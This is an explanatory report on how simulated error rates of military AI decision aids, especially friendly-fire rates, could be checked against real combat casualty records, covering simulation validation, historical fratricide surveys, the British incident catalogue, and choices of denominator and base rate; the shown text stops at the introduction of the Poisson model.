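# Validating simulated performance of AI decision aids against real combat casualty data

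## What does it mean to check a simulated error rate against combat?

An AI decision aid gives a soldier, pilot or commander information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces test these aids in simulations before using them in combat, and the tests produce error rates, such as how often users fired on their own side, let an enemy go or picked the wrong target. Checking such a rate against combat means comparing it with what happens when people use the aid against a real enemy. No published study appears to have made that comparison in full for a modern AI aid, so an answer has to come from related evidence.

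In an invented example, an army runs infantry squads through a simulated battle. Squads with an AI decision aid fire on friendly troops 2% of the times they open fire, and squads without it do so 4% of the time. If the army then went to war, what would it have to record to learn whether the 2% figure was right?

The army would need to know how many times squads with the aid fired on friends, including the times they missed. It would also need to know how many times those squads fired at all, because two incidents in a hundred engagements is a very different result from two in ten thousand. Analysts divide the number of incidents by this second number, called the exposure, which measures the opportunity for error in engagements, sorties or days of combat. The army would also need a record of whether the aid was on in each engagement and what it showed. To confirm the gap between 2% and 4%,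 it would need the same data for squads without the aid in similar terrain, light and confusion. Routine casualty reporting covers the dead and the wounded but omits most of this other information.

### What the aids do, and how an engagement can go wrong

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead. A target recogniser labels the objects in images from a camera or thermal sight, usually with a confidence score. In air defence, a radar records an object's positions over time as a track, and a track classifier marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown based on clues such as speed, height, course and the reply to an electronic identification signal.

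Planning tools are used earlier in the targeting process, to propose what to strike or which weapon to use. Wood and colleagues describe two Israeli examples. Lavender uses phone, messaging and social-media patterns to rank people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Gospel locates and evaluates buildings and other structures. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any destructive action. A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human input at the time is an autonomous weapon, not a decision aid.

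These systems fail in different ways. A recogniser may mislabel a friendly vehicle in the few seconds a gunner spends looking at it. A planning tool may put the wrong building on a list days before the strike, and the strike can then hit that building even if everyone involved does their job correctly. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often fails to carry over to another. Similarly, a 2% error rate measured on a recogniser is no evidence about a planning tool.

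Much of this work serves combat identification, which means telling friend, enemy and neutral apart well enough to decide whether to fire. The object in view either is a valid target or is not, and the person either fires or holds fire, so an engagement decision has four possible outcomes. Suppose that in the invented case each group of squads met 1,000 objects, 600 of them enemies and 400 friends:

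| Outcome | What happens | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct engagement | Enemy present, squad fires | 490 | 480 |
| Missed enemy | Enemy present, squad holds fire | 110 | 120 |
| Attack on friend or civilian | No valid target, squad fires | 10 | 20 |
| Correct restraint | No valid target, squad holds fire | 390 | 380 |

The 2% and 4% rates come from 500 shots by each group. An engagement error is a missed enemy or an attack on a friend or civilian. Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is narrower and covers only a force's accidental attacks on its own or allied personnel or equipment. The result also depends on the base rate, the share of encountered objects that are hostile. The base rate here is 60%. If it were 90%, the same squads with the same skill would have had a rate near 0.3% instead of 2%.

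Civilian deaths fit the table less neatly than friendly fire does. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents. Some followed from a deliberate judgment that the military gain outweighed the harm to civilians. The vast majority came from human error, in which decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. The third row covers mistaking a civilian for a combatant, but not failing to notice a family next door to a genuine enemy position. In that case the target itself may have been valid, and an aid that only labels targets might do nothing to prevent the error.

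### Simulations, and what it takes to validate one

The meaning of the 2% depends on the kind of simulation that produced it. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems, so the programmers had to supply the chance that a soldier mistakes a friend for an enemy. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as in a cockpit or gunnery trainer, so the mistakes are real, though nobody is in danger. A live simulation puts real people and real equipment into a mock fight. One exercise can mix all three kinds.

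Modellers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a simulation matches the features of the world that affect the result, and those features depend on the question. In a study of friendly fire, high-quality graphics add little fidelity if the simulation never puts friendly troops where a soldier expects the enemy.

Armed forces decide whether to trust a model through a formal procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's concept and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. During validation,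 a simulation's output is compared with real-world data, called the referent.

In the invented case, verification would include checking that the simulated gunsight blurs at the range the designers specified. Validators would compare the squads' mistakes in the simulation with those squads make outdoors or in war. An official would then accredit the simulation for a use such as deciding whether to buy the aid.

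The phrase about intended use matters most here. The department requires a detailed statement of the class of problem, how the model will be applied to it and the kind of output. A simulator can be good for teaching gunners to recognize tank silhouettes but worthless for predicting how often they will shoot at their own side. Validation therefore applies only to a specific use, and certifying a simulator for training doesn't show that it predicts error rates accurately.

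The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists combat events among the sources of live data for validating simulations, along with tests, experiments and training. Wartime records are therefore an accepted basis for comparison, at least on paper, but testers have to match the conditions of the live data to those of the simulated runs, since a model may be valid under some conditions and not others. For example, an error rate simulated for night fighting in open desert has to be checked against combat records from the same conditions.

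Testers also must not validate a model with data used to build, fit or train it. If the designers adjusted their simulated soldiers until the friendly-fire rate matched that of a past war, testers can no longer use that war to confirm the rate.

The manual also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which does not. An army could run its simulated battle a million times, estimate an error rate of 2.00% with a tiny margin of error, and still be wrong by a factor of three because the scenario left something out.

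### The chain from a classifier's accuracy to a rate in war

A developer's test score measures the accuracy of the classifier alone. That accuracy is evidence of how well a person and the aid perform together, which is evidence of the error rate in a simulated operation, which in turn is evidence of the error rate in war. Each of these three inferences can fail.

Testers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on images or tracks whose true identity they know. The relevant measure for friendly fire is the false-hostile rate, the share of friendly or neutral objects that the classifier labels hostile. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 friendly vehicles and labels 50 of them hostile, a false-hostile rate of 5%. Soldiers overrule 40 of those labels and fire on the other 10 vehicles. They also fire on 5 vehicles that the classifier labelled correctly, so soldiers using the classifier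 attack 15 friendly vehicles in total.

Now the manufacturer improves the recogniser so that it mislabels only 30 vehicles, but the soldiers have come to trust it and overrule just 5 of those errors. They fire on the other 25 vehicles, plus the same 5 as before, so attacks on friendly vehicles double even though the classifier is better. These numbers are made up, but the mechanism is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision aids. Researchers can't infer the combined performance of person and aid from the software's score, so they have to run an experiment with people.

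A simulated operation adds factors that such an experiment leaves out, including how often friendly forces come into view, whether the radio works, and the rules for when to fire. War adds fear, an enemy who is trying to deceive, and conditions that no scenario writer thought of. Engineers call a difference between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

Casualty data can test only the last step, from the simulated operation to war. If the wartime rate is 6%, the data cannot show whether the classifier failed on muddy vehicles, the soldiers trusted it too much, or the scenario included too few friendly forces. To find out, investigators need logs of what the aid displayed and accounts from the people who used it.

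Agreement between the simulated and combat error rates is also ambiguous, because flaws in a simulation can cancel out. A simulation might have unrealistically clear air, which reduces mistakes, and unrealistically many friendly forces in the line of fire, which increases them. It can then match the combat error rate by luck, but it will probably not match the rate in the next war.

### Three claims that need different evidence

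The army in the invented case could be claiming that squads with the aid fire on friendly troops in 2% of engagements, that squads do better with the aid than without it, or only that this aid is better than a competitor's. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Matching the absolute error rate is the most demanding test of a simulation, because the simulation must correctly reproduce everything that affects the rate, including the mix of friends and enemies. The comparison also requires a wartime record with full counts of incidents and engagements. Historical rates are themselves uncertain and give at best a rough idea of the range to expect.

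A simulation can correctly predict the proportion of errors an aid prevents even if its absolute error rates are wrong. Suppose it gives error rates of 2% with the aid and 4% without it, and the war shows 0.5% and 1%. Both simulated rates were four times too high, but the aid still halved the errors, as in the simulation. The absolute reduction, however, was half a percentage point instead of two. Checking the relative improvement in combat requires a fair comparison group, which war seldom provides. If commanders give the aid to their best-trained units first, those units would have made fewer mistakes anyway. If everyone gets it at once, the only comparison is with the months before, when the fighting may have been different.

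Ranking two aids requires the least accuracy from a simulation, because many of its faults affect both aids alike and cancel out. But an aid that depends on a data link may rank first in a simulation with perfect communications and second under jamming. Testing a ranking against casualty data requires that both aids were used in combat under similar conditions, so an army that bought only one of them will never have the data.

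### What casualty records contain

For this purpose, casualty data are chiefly records of whom the fire hit and who fired it. The US system makes it awkward to find out who fired. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008, 2023 version), a casualty report gives a type (hostile or non-hostile), a status and a category. Friendly fire is classed separately as a "circumstance", and a soldier killed by mistake when his own side fires at what it believes is the enemy counts as a hostile casualty. The categories include killed in action and died of wounds, but not friendly fire. Category totals therefore mix these deaths with deaths from enemy fire, and an analyst has to read the descriptions of individual cases to separate them.

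The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) has a broader definition that includes incidents that only damage or destroy equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy reported no casualties or major injuries, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). A simulation would count this incident as two attacks on friendly aircraft, even though it would add nothing to a count of deaths.

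The other outcomes are harder to trace in casualty records. A missed enemy may later kill someone, but nothing links that death to the earlier decision to hold fire. Correct restraint produces no casualty at all. Civilian deaths are covered separately in an annual report to Congress by the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself), which draws on the reports of civilian casualties it has received and assessed.

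The Pentagon has also just changed its term for friendly fire. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected. Two days later, US Central Command reported a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would drop the term "friendly fire". It will instead use "incorrect targeting" for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

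The definition changed along with the label. The older definitions required a mistake or accident, a force that was fighting an enemy or believed it was, and some death, wound or damage. Parnell's wording includes none of these conditions. Taken literally, it covers a missile that misses, so later counts could rise even if units fire on each other just as often as before.

The new term also resembles phrases that people already use for other things. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes about strikes that killed civilians, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In its *Management Advisory*, whose full text remains secret, the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General advised the department to standardize its targeting terminology.

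Totals can also change for administrative reasons. Toropin (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had moved four American troops who died in renewed fighting with Iran from the Iran war's death toll to a new category. Anyone who extends a count of friendly fire past 2026 will have to search under both terms, use one definition throughout, and classify each incident by what happened.

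## How often have forces hit their own side in real wars?

Better evidence puts friendly fire at 10% or more of a force's casualties, at least in the few campaigns where doctors tried to establish who had fired each shot. For years the standard figure was less than 2%. Both figures are shares of casualties, so neither gives the chance that a soldier who opens fire is aiming at a friend. The closest measure is a British count of incidents per day of ground fighting. It comes to about one incident for every four to fourteen days a battalion-sized unit spends in the field, including incidents that hurt nobody.

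### Where the 2% came from

The figure became standard through *Amicicide* (1982), by Charles Shrader, a US Army lieutenant colonel. He collected 269 incidents involving nearly 4,000 casualties from military histories, official records and veterans' recollections. Most of the incidents were from the Second World War. Such a collection can help show how friendly fire happens, but it can't produce a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the sources left out and there is no matching total of casualties to divide by.

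Shrader reached 2% another way, from a few rough figures. A French general, Alexandre Percin, had alleged that French artillery caused 75,000 of France's own casualties in the First World War, about 1.5% of the total. Two of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea were hit by their own side. US statistics for Korea included a category for accidents with a unit's own weapons (1.6% of casualties), and those for Vietnam included one called "misadventure" (2.85% of hostile deaths), but Shrader didn't know what either category covered. He called such data "slim and slippery" but still concluded that friendly fire accounted for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle".

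Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, traced the French figure of 75,000 to a 1915 survey of rear hospitals, which found that French guns had hit 2.2% of the patients with artillery wounds. Percin applied that percentage to all 3.3 million French artillery casualties of the war. His total therefore left out rifles, machine guns and bombs, and the percentage came only from men who had lived long enough to reach a rear hospital. Percin thought the total was far too low, but a US Army infantry textbook later repeated it without his warning.

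Other writers then repeated the 2%. According to Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, the military historian Trevor Dupuy gave the same figure in 1990 without citing a source. After the 1991 Gulf War, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* judged the new casualty figures against it. Shrader eventually told a reporter that his number "wasn't by any means scientifically derived".

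### How doctors worked out who had fired

A sound estimate of how often friendly fire occurs requires a complete list of casualties from a period of fighting and evidence of whose weapon hit each person. A few medical teams have collected both, usually while studying something else.

James Hopkins, a US Army battalion surgeon, attributed 18% of 370 casualties in his units to American weapons fired by Americans. The units fought on the Pacific island of New Georgia in 1943 and in Burma in 1944. To learn whether body armour would save lives, Hopkins kept a diary of what had hit each man who reached his aid station, through which all his units' casualties passed. He filled the gaps by interviewing survivors during the rest period after each campaign. Sa'adah, an Army doctor who reanalysed Hopkins's data, removed cases such as rifles that went off during cleaning, because the Army's later definition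 of fratricide requires that the shooter meant to hit the enemy. This reduced the share to 14%.

A larger team of three surgeons, a pathologist, technicians and ordnance staff worked on the island of Bougainville in 1944. They interviewed the wounded, took X-rays, identified recovered bullets and fragments, and performed autopsies on about a quarter of the dead. They attributed 12% of nearly 1,800 casualties to American fire. Under the Army's later definition, the share was 15% among all the dead and 24% among those who had an autopsy. Autopsies may have revealed friendly fire that would otherwise have been missed. But the team chose which bodies to autopsy based on workload and the bodies' condition, and the 24% represents only 22 deaths.

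In the biggest survey, about 125 people gathered data on Army casualties in Vietnam between 1967 and 1969. The published tables list the type of weapon but not who fired it. Sa'adah therefore counted the casualties from four weapons that the enemy was unlikely to be using: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine. These weapons caused 11% of the casualties.

This method can overcount friendly fire because the Viet Cong captured some M16s. Steinweg describes a companion study with eleven deaths from M16 bullets, in which the records attributed four to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and left the other six unexplained. The method can also undercount friendly fire. Sa'adah's count excludes the more than 1,400 casualties from mortars and hand grenades because the tables don't separate American weapons from the enemy's.

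| Survey | Casualties | Share from friendly fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One regiment's aid station, France, 1918 | 82 | 10% |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% (four weapon types only) |

Steinweg adds smaller cases, such as the 1989 invasion of Panama, where friendly fire killed 3 of the 23 Americans who died in action. He concludes that the share held steady at 10 to 15% through most of the century's conflicts. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report for the US Congress, suggested that 15 to 20% might be normal.

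These three reports rest largely on the same data, since the Office of Technology Assessment used Sa'adah's table of surveys and Steinweg credits Sa'adah with introducing him to the topic. Apart from the small French sample, the surveys cover infantry fighting in Asia and the Pacific, much of it in jungle, and none covers the tank battles of Europe or North Africa. In one regiment in Korea, friendly rifles and pistols caused 3 of 44 bullet wounds, about 7%, which is below Steinweg's range but leaves out artillery.

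If the surveys are wrong, they most likely undercount friendly fire, because investigators blamed it only when they had positive evidence and otherwise recorded a wound as hostile or unknown. The surveys are good enough to reject 2% as a general figure, but they don't establish that 10 to 15% is a constant that a simulation should reproduce.

### The Gulf in 1991 and Iraq in 2003

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths, or 24%, and 72 of 467 non-fatal battle casualties, or 15%. Together, these make up 107 of the 615 killed and wounded, or 17%. Sa'adah and Steinweg use slightly different totals, with 146 deaths, but reach the same overall percentage. Steinweg also reports that American fire destroyed 77% of the combat vehicles US forces lost.

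The share was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. Had other combat causes killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total. In an extreme case, 35,000 American and Canadian troops landed on the Aleutian island of Kiska in August 1943, expecting a hard fight, but the Japanese had already left. Twenty-eight men died and fifty were wounded, most of them shot by mistake in the fog. A simulation can't be judged by its friendly-fire share of casualties unless it also gets the enemy's effectiveness right.

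The Gulf War also left unusually clear evidence. American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which leave a trace that no Iraqi weapon could have produced. In the Second World War, US warships fired shells containing coloured dye so that each crew could pick out its own splashes. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found nineteen hits marked in green, the colour of another American cruiser, the San Francisco. Most weapons leave no such trace. Even the Gulf figures may be too low, since Sa'adah found no statement that investigators had checked the source of fire for every casualty.

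For the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) gives a preliminary figure of 115 US battle deaths, about 11% of them (around 13) from friendly fire. Other combat causes killed similar numbers in the two wars, 113 in 1991 and about 102 in 2003, so the share was lower in 2003 because friendly fire killed fewer people, not because the enemy was deadlier.

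It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to technology. By 2003 many units had systems that displayed the positions of friendly forces on a digital map, but the two campaigns also differed in many other ways, and with numbers this small a single air strike can change the percentage a good deal. In one 2003 incident, a Marine air controller called in American A-10 attack aircraft against a company of Marines because he believed no friendly unit was farther north than his own. US Patriot missile batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft that year, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. A final official percentage for 2003 is hard to find, as is any comparable figure for later years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

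### The British catalogue

Casualty surveys miss incidents that hurt nobody, and they usually explain little about causes. The largest public attempt to fill that gap is a British catalogue of historical incidents. In the early 1990s, government analysts tried to simulate battles that included friendly fire and largely failed, partly because they had so little data. Staff at what is now the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) began the catalogue in 1996 as an unofficial project. Paul Syms, who worked on it, describes it in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008).

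The compilers searched more than 300 sources for the first edition, published in 2004 with 1,318 incidents. They used the few specialist books on friendly fire, official studies, general military histories (which typically gave two to six incidents each), obituaries and web pages. By 2008 they had about 2,600 incidents.

Each entry has, where the sources allow:

- the date, time and place, and whether the incident was an actual attack or a near miss
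- who attacked whom, and whether it happened by day or night and in or out of combat
- a short factual account, with killed, wounded and equipment losses
- one or more causes, from nine categories plus "unknown"
- whether the victims fired back
- the sources, with a rating of how far to trust the record

The nine causes are command and control, communications, navigation, electronic identification equipment, visual or other physical identification, movement, weapons, deliberate acts, and accidents. Analysts can filter incidents by confidence rating, for example to drop those that rest on a weak source.

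Half of the twentieth-century incidents were attacks by ground forces on other ground forces. Aircraft attacking ground forces made up 19%, and Syms gives 9% each for ships attacking ships and aircraft attacking aircraft. Attacks from one environment to another, such as air to land or sea to air, made up 32%. Artillery and other indirect fire was a major cause in both world wars but has not been one since Vietnam. Air attacks on ground troops appeared to make up a growing share of incidents, and they tend to cause more casualties per incident.

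The two most common causes were a failure to identify the target's physical features, in 40% of incidents, and command and control errors, in 37% of those with a known cause. The two often occurred together. Typically, poor command or communication put a unit somewhere that others didn't expect it, and someone then failed to recognise it. Entries have about 1.5 causes on average. Syms considers this a serious underestimate, because researchers who study a single incident in depth keep finding more.

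Shrader, using a smaller sample, gave identification less weight. He attributed 26 of his 58 cases of ground troops firing on one another to poor coordination between units, 15 to misidentification, and 11 to inexperience or poor fire discipline. He assigned one main cause per incident and Dstl allowed several, which probably explains much of the difference. Either way, an aid that only labels targets directly addresses a minority of incidents. A tool that shows where friendly units are could affect others, but a simulation that tests only target recognition would not measure the tool's benefit.

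### Incidents per day of fighting

To compare wars of different sizes, Syms divided the number of incidents by unit-days, where one unit-day is one battalion-sized unit in combat for one day. He did this for three recent British campaigns in which his team believed it knew of most incidents and all the fatal ones. The counts cover British land forces and include near misses. Syms also cites a sample from one division in Normandy in 1944.

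| Campaign | Incidents | Unit-days | Incidents per unit-day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normandy, 1944 (one division) | not given | not given | about 0.1 |
| Falklands, 1982 | 20 | 242 | 0.08 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 20 | 87 | 0.23 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 46 | 637 | 0.07 |

Syms calls these rates broadly similar. He infers that friendly fire over the past sixty years has depended more on "human factors" than on technology, since people under stress and short of information keep making the same mistakes. If that were right, it would suggest that new equipment seldom changes the rate much, which would matter a great deal for AI decision aids.

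The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The rate in Kuwait was about three times the rate in the Falklands or Iraq. At the combined rate for those two wars, the British would have had six or seven incidents in their 87 unit-days in Kuwait, but they had twenty. Syms attributes the difference to the pace of operations, because the ground war in Kuwait was short and intense, the Falklands campaign had a lull in the middle, and in 2003 British units mostly took over from American ones against a weaker enemy. That is plausible, but it makes the unit-day a poor measure of exposure, since a battalion waiting in a trench counts the same as one attacking through the night. If differences in the intensity of fighting can triple the rate per unit-day, they could also mask a large effect of technology.

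The Normandy rate of 0.1 is also probably too low. Researchers could ask about the 1982, 1991 and 2003 campaigns while many participants were alive and inquiries were fresh, but they had much less chance of finding an incident from 1944 in which nobody died. Friendly fire may therefore have become less common since Normandy.

Even if the rate were constant, technology could have strong effects that cancel out. Syms mentions satellite navigation, which helps units avoid straying into each other's fire, and the thermal sights of 1991, which let gunners shoot at hot shapes too far away to identify. An aid that only helped prevent friendly fire, as satellite navigation does, could cut the rate considerably. To test a particular device's effect, researchers would need to compare units that had it with similar units that lacked it, and Syms's four averages don't allow that comparison.

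The figures are still useful as a rough check. If a simulated battalion in a conventional ground war had one incident every two hundred days, or three every day, the simulation's designers would need to explain why. They would learn very little from a rate of 0.05 or 0.2 incidents a day.

### What the records leave out

Most of the gaps begin with the people who write the first account. When a shell lands on a platoon, its members often don't know where it came from, and officers avoid speculating in the unit's war diary. Shrader adds that commanders may keep quiet to protect reputations, morale or relations with a neighbouring unit. Medical staff focus on treating the wound and generally have no reason to record whose weapon caused it. Official inquiries look at causes, but Syms found that it usually takes several years before they report, memoirs appear and historians can examine an incident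 properly.

More digital data hasn't solved this, because by 2008 British forces were bringing back several terabytes of electronic records from each deployment, more than Dstl could search. The clues to an incident may be in such an archive without anyone having connected them.

Near misses are the most poorly recorded friendly-fire incidents. A soldier who fires at someone on their own side and misses may never learn of the mistake, and one who does has little reason to report it. This gap is a serious problem for validating a simulation, because a simulator records every mistaken shot, whether or not it hits. The Dstl catalogue has a field for near misses, but it can include only those that somebody wrote down.

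The catalogue's counts also depend on what its compilers could read. It lists 1,130 incidents from the Second World War, a number Syms attributes to the biases of English-language literature and of the contributors. The incidents it lists from earlier wars are mainly disasters or cases with famous victims. A small peak in the 1810s comes almost entirely from one officer's research on the Battle of Waterloo. The 2000s were on course for the highest count since the 1940s, but Syms thinks this is due to better reporting, since there was more fighting in Vietnam than in the wars of the 2000s. The number of entries per decade therefore can't show whether friendly fire is becoming more common.

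Sample size becomes a problem as soon as an analyst asks a specific question. Syms regards about 30 incidents as the minimum for statistical work and says a few filters can reduce 2,600 entries to roughly that number. Someone validating a simulation of night fighting between tanks with thermal sights might have only a handful of incidents to use, from one or two wars.

The catalogue seems to have no American equivalent. Christopher Lawrence, who runs a research institute on military history, writes in *Four Friendly Fire Reports* that two US analysts, Chuck Hawkins and Gene Visco, pressed for a full study, but that the Department of Defense did not fund one. Lawrence posted the British papers after Syms sent them to him.

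### Aircraft losses since 2024

Friendly fire appears to have destroyed at least five American combat aircraft in the past two years. The USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in 2024, Kuwaiti defences brought down three F-15Es in March 2026, and an F-16 was lost in December 2026.

The public evidence about causes is uneven. In the Gettysburg case, the ship misidentified friendly jets. For the F-15Es, the evidence shows which country's forces fired but not why they mistook the aircraft for enemies. US Central Command's finding on the F-16 is preliminary and doesn't establish whether the error began with a sensor, a message, a procedure or a person's judgment. There is no public evidence that an AI decision aid contributed to any of these losses. Air defence crews have long used automated systems to track and classify aircraft, so a computer's involvement doesn't show that AI was at fault.

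The cluster looks unusual compared with the Dstl catalogue, where attacks on aircraft, whether from land, sea or air, make up only 15% of twentieth-century incidents. But these losses came from operations that relied heavily on aircraft and missiles, so more of the opportunities for error were in the air. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need to know how many friendly flights passed within range of a crew ready to fire, and how often such a crew wrongly classified an aircraft as hostile but held fire.

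## How can a simulated rate and a wartime rate be put on the same scale?

A simulated rate and a wartime rate are comparable only if both count the same kind of mistake and divide that count by the same kind of opportunity to make it. The mix of friends and enemies also has to match, or analysts have to correct for the difference. Wartime records rarely allow all of this. Even when they do, friendly fire is so rare that data from a whole campaign can leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of two or more.

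### Why a share of casualties is not an error rate

Friendly fire's share of deaths depends on how many people the enemy kills. If F is the number of deaths from friendly fire and E the number from enemy action, the share is F / (F + E). With the American figures for the 1991 Gulf War, F = 35 and E = 113, the share is 24%. With the same 35 deaths and E = 3,000, it is about 1%. The formula doesn't include how often troops fired or how many friendly troops came into their sights, so the 24% can't be converted into a rate per engagement.

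The share can fall while a force's total losses rise. The Office of Technology Assessment warns in the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* that very strict measures against friendly fire could reduce a force's effectiveness so much that the enemy kills more of its troops. If such measures had cut F to 30 in the Gulf but raised E to 170, the share would have dropped to 15% while total deaths rose from 148 to 200.

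Another problem is that the share groups deaths by the victims' force, whereas a simulated error rate measures the shooters' mistakes. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) list deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by cause. Friendly fire accounts for 6 of 14 British combat deaths (43%) and 19 of 109 American ones (17%). But the British six include the two crew of a Tornado shot down by an American Patriot battery, and their deaths are no evidence of how carefully British troops fire. The American count is also unsettled, since the preliminary figure of 11% implies about 13 deaths rather than 19.

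The share is still useful for setting priorities. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that in a war the United States is sure to win, planners should tackle the causes of casualties in order of importance. For a war against an equal enemy, it preferred to compare friendly-fire losses with enemy losses, because relative attrition helps decide who wins. The 35 American friendly-fire deaths equal less than 0.2% of the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead.

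### Counting the same mistakes

Analysts also have to agree on what to count. Gadsden and Outteridge describe a working group from Canada, the United States, Australia and Britain whose members found that they were misunderstanding one another because their national definitions differed on whether the shooter meant to hit the target, whether neutral victims counted, and how much harm had to result.

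The group also found two meanings of "near miss". A soldier may prepare to fire but recognise the friend at the last minute, or may fire and miss. A simulated rate of attacks on friends includes the second kind but not the first, and the wartime count has to do the same, although war records capture few shots that missed.

Counting near misses can change the rate several times over. Goldsmith (1986), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, studied mock battles at a US Army centre in the California desert, where vehicles fire lasers instead of shells and a computer records many of the hits. In 83 battles, Goldsmith found 77 events in which a vehicle fired at or close to its own side, but only 18 were kills. The rate is therefore 0.9 events per battle with near misses and 0.2 without them. Goldsmith analysed only the kills, because many of the near misses may have been shots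 aimed at an enemy vehicle when a friendly one was close to the laser beam.

### What to divide by

Simulations can supply almost any denominator, but war records can't:

| Denominator | In a simulation | In war records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casualties | Yes | Usually | Depends on how well the enemy fights |
| Unit-days | Yes | Often possible to reconstruct | Treats a day of waiting like a day of attacking |
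| Sorties | Yes, for aircraft | Usually | One flight may pass many air defence crews |
| Shots | Yes | Rarely, except as ammunition used | One mistake may involve one shot or fifty |
| Engagements | Yes | Rarely | Analysts must decide where one ends and the next begins |
| Friendly objects encountered | Yes | Almost never | Includes friends whom nobody fired on or noticed |

The denominators that best capture the opportunity for error are at the bottom of the table, where war records are weakest. Unit-days are the most practical common ground for land forces, but a simulated rate per engagement then needs converting:

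incidents per unit-day = engagements per unit-day × errors per engagement

Suppose the army in the invented case goes to war and records 0.1 incidents per unit-day. If a battalion opens fire five times a day, the error rate is 2% of engagements, the same as in the simulation. If it opens fire a hundred times a day, the error rate is 0.1%, and the simulated figure was twenty times too high. The army could estimate the average number of engagements per unit-day from the logs and video of a random sample of unit-days, although the estimate would add its own uncertainty.

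The choice of denominator can also change whether an aid appears to help or harm. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that better identification may let troops engage at longer range. As a result, they may fire more often. An aid that halves errors per engagement but triples the number of engagements raises the number of incidents per day by 50%. A commander deciding whether to buy the aid would need both the rate per engagement and the rate per day, along with the number of enemies it helped to hit.

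### The mix of friends and enemies

The chance of hitting a friend depends heavily on how many friends are around. Multiplying the number of friends met by the false-hostile rate gives the expected number of friends classified as hostile. Multiplying the number of enemies met by the detection rate (the share of enemies correctly classified as hostile) gives the expected number of enemies classified as hostile. If people fire at everything classified as hostile, then:

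attacks on friends per attack on an enemy = (friends met × false-hostile rate) ÷ (enemies met × detection rate)

If people using an aid have a false-hostile rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 95%, and they encounter one friend for every enemy, they make about one attack on a friend for every 950 attacks on enemies (0.001/0.95). If the same people and aid encounter 1,000 friends for every enemy, they make about 1.05 attacks on friends for every attack on an enemy (1/0.95). The Defense Science Board (2005) put the ratio for Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 at about 4,000 friends for every enemy.

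The formula also shows why a simulation should report separately the share of friends fired on and the share of enemies fired on. In the invented case, squads with the aid fired on 10 of the 400 friends they met (2.5%) and 490 of the 600 enemies (82%). If squads in a war met ten friends for every enemy, the same two rates would mean that 23% of their shots were at friends, compared with 2% in the simulation. If the army publishes both rates, analysts can combine them with the mix of friends and enemies in a real campaign.

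This correction assumes that the two rates stay the same when the mix changes, which is doubtful. In training exercises described by the Office of Technology Assessment, air defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Gunners who see almost only friendly aircraft may become more careful, and the formula would then predict too many errors.

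The rate also depends on range. Tank crews in training made fewer mistaken attacks at shorter ranges, except at very short range, where the confusion of close combat pushed the rate up again. A careful comparison would estimate the rates separately for each range and type of fighting, then weight them by how common each was in the war.

### What a few incidents can show

Even with a perfect count and the right denominator, the number of incidents in a campaign depends partly on chance. The standard model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average count is μ, the probability of exactly y events is e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!.

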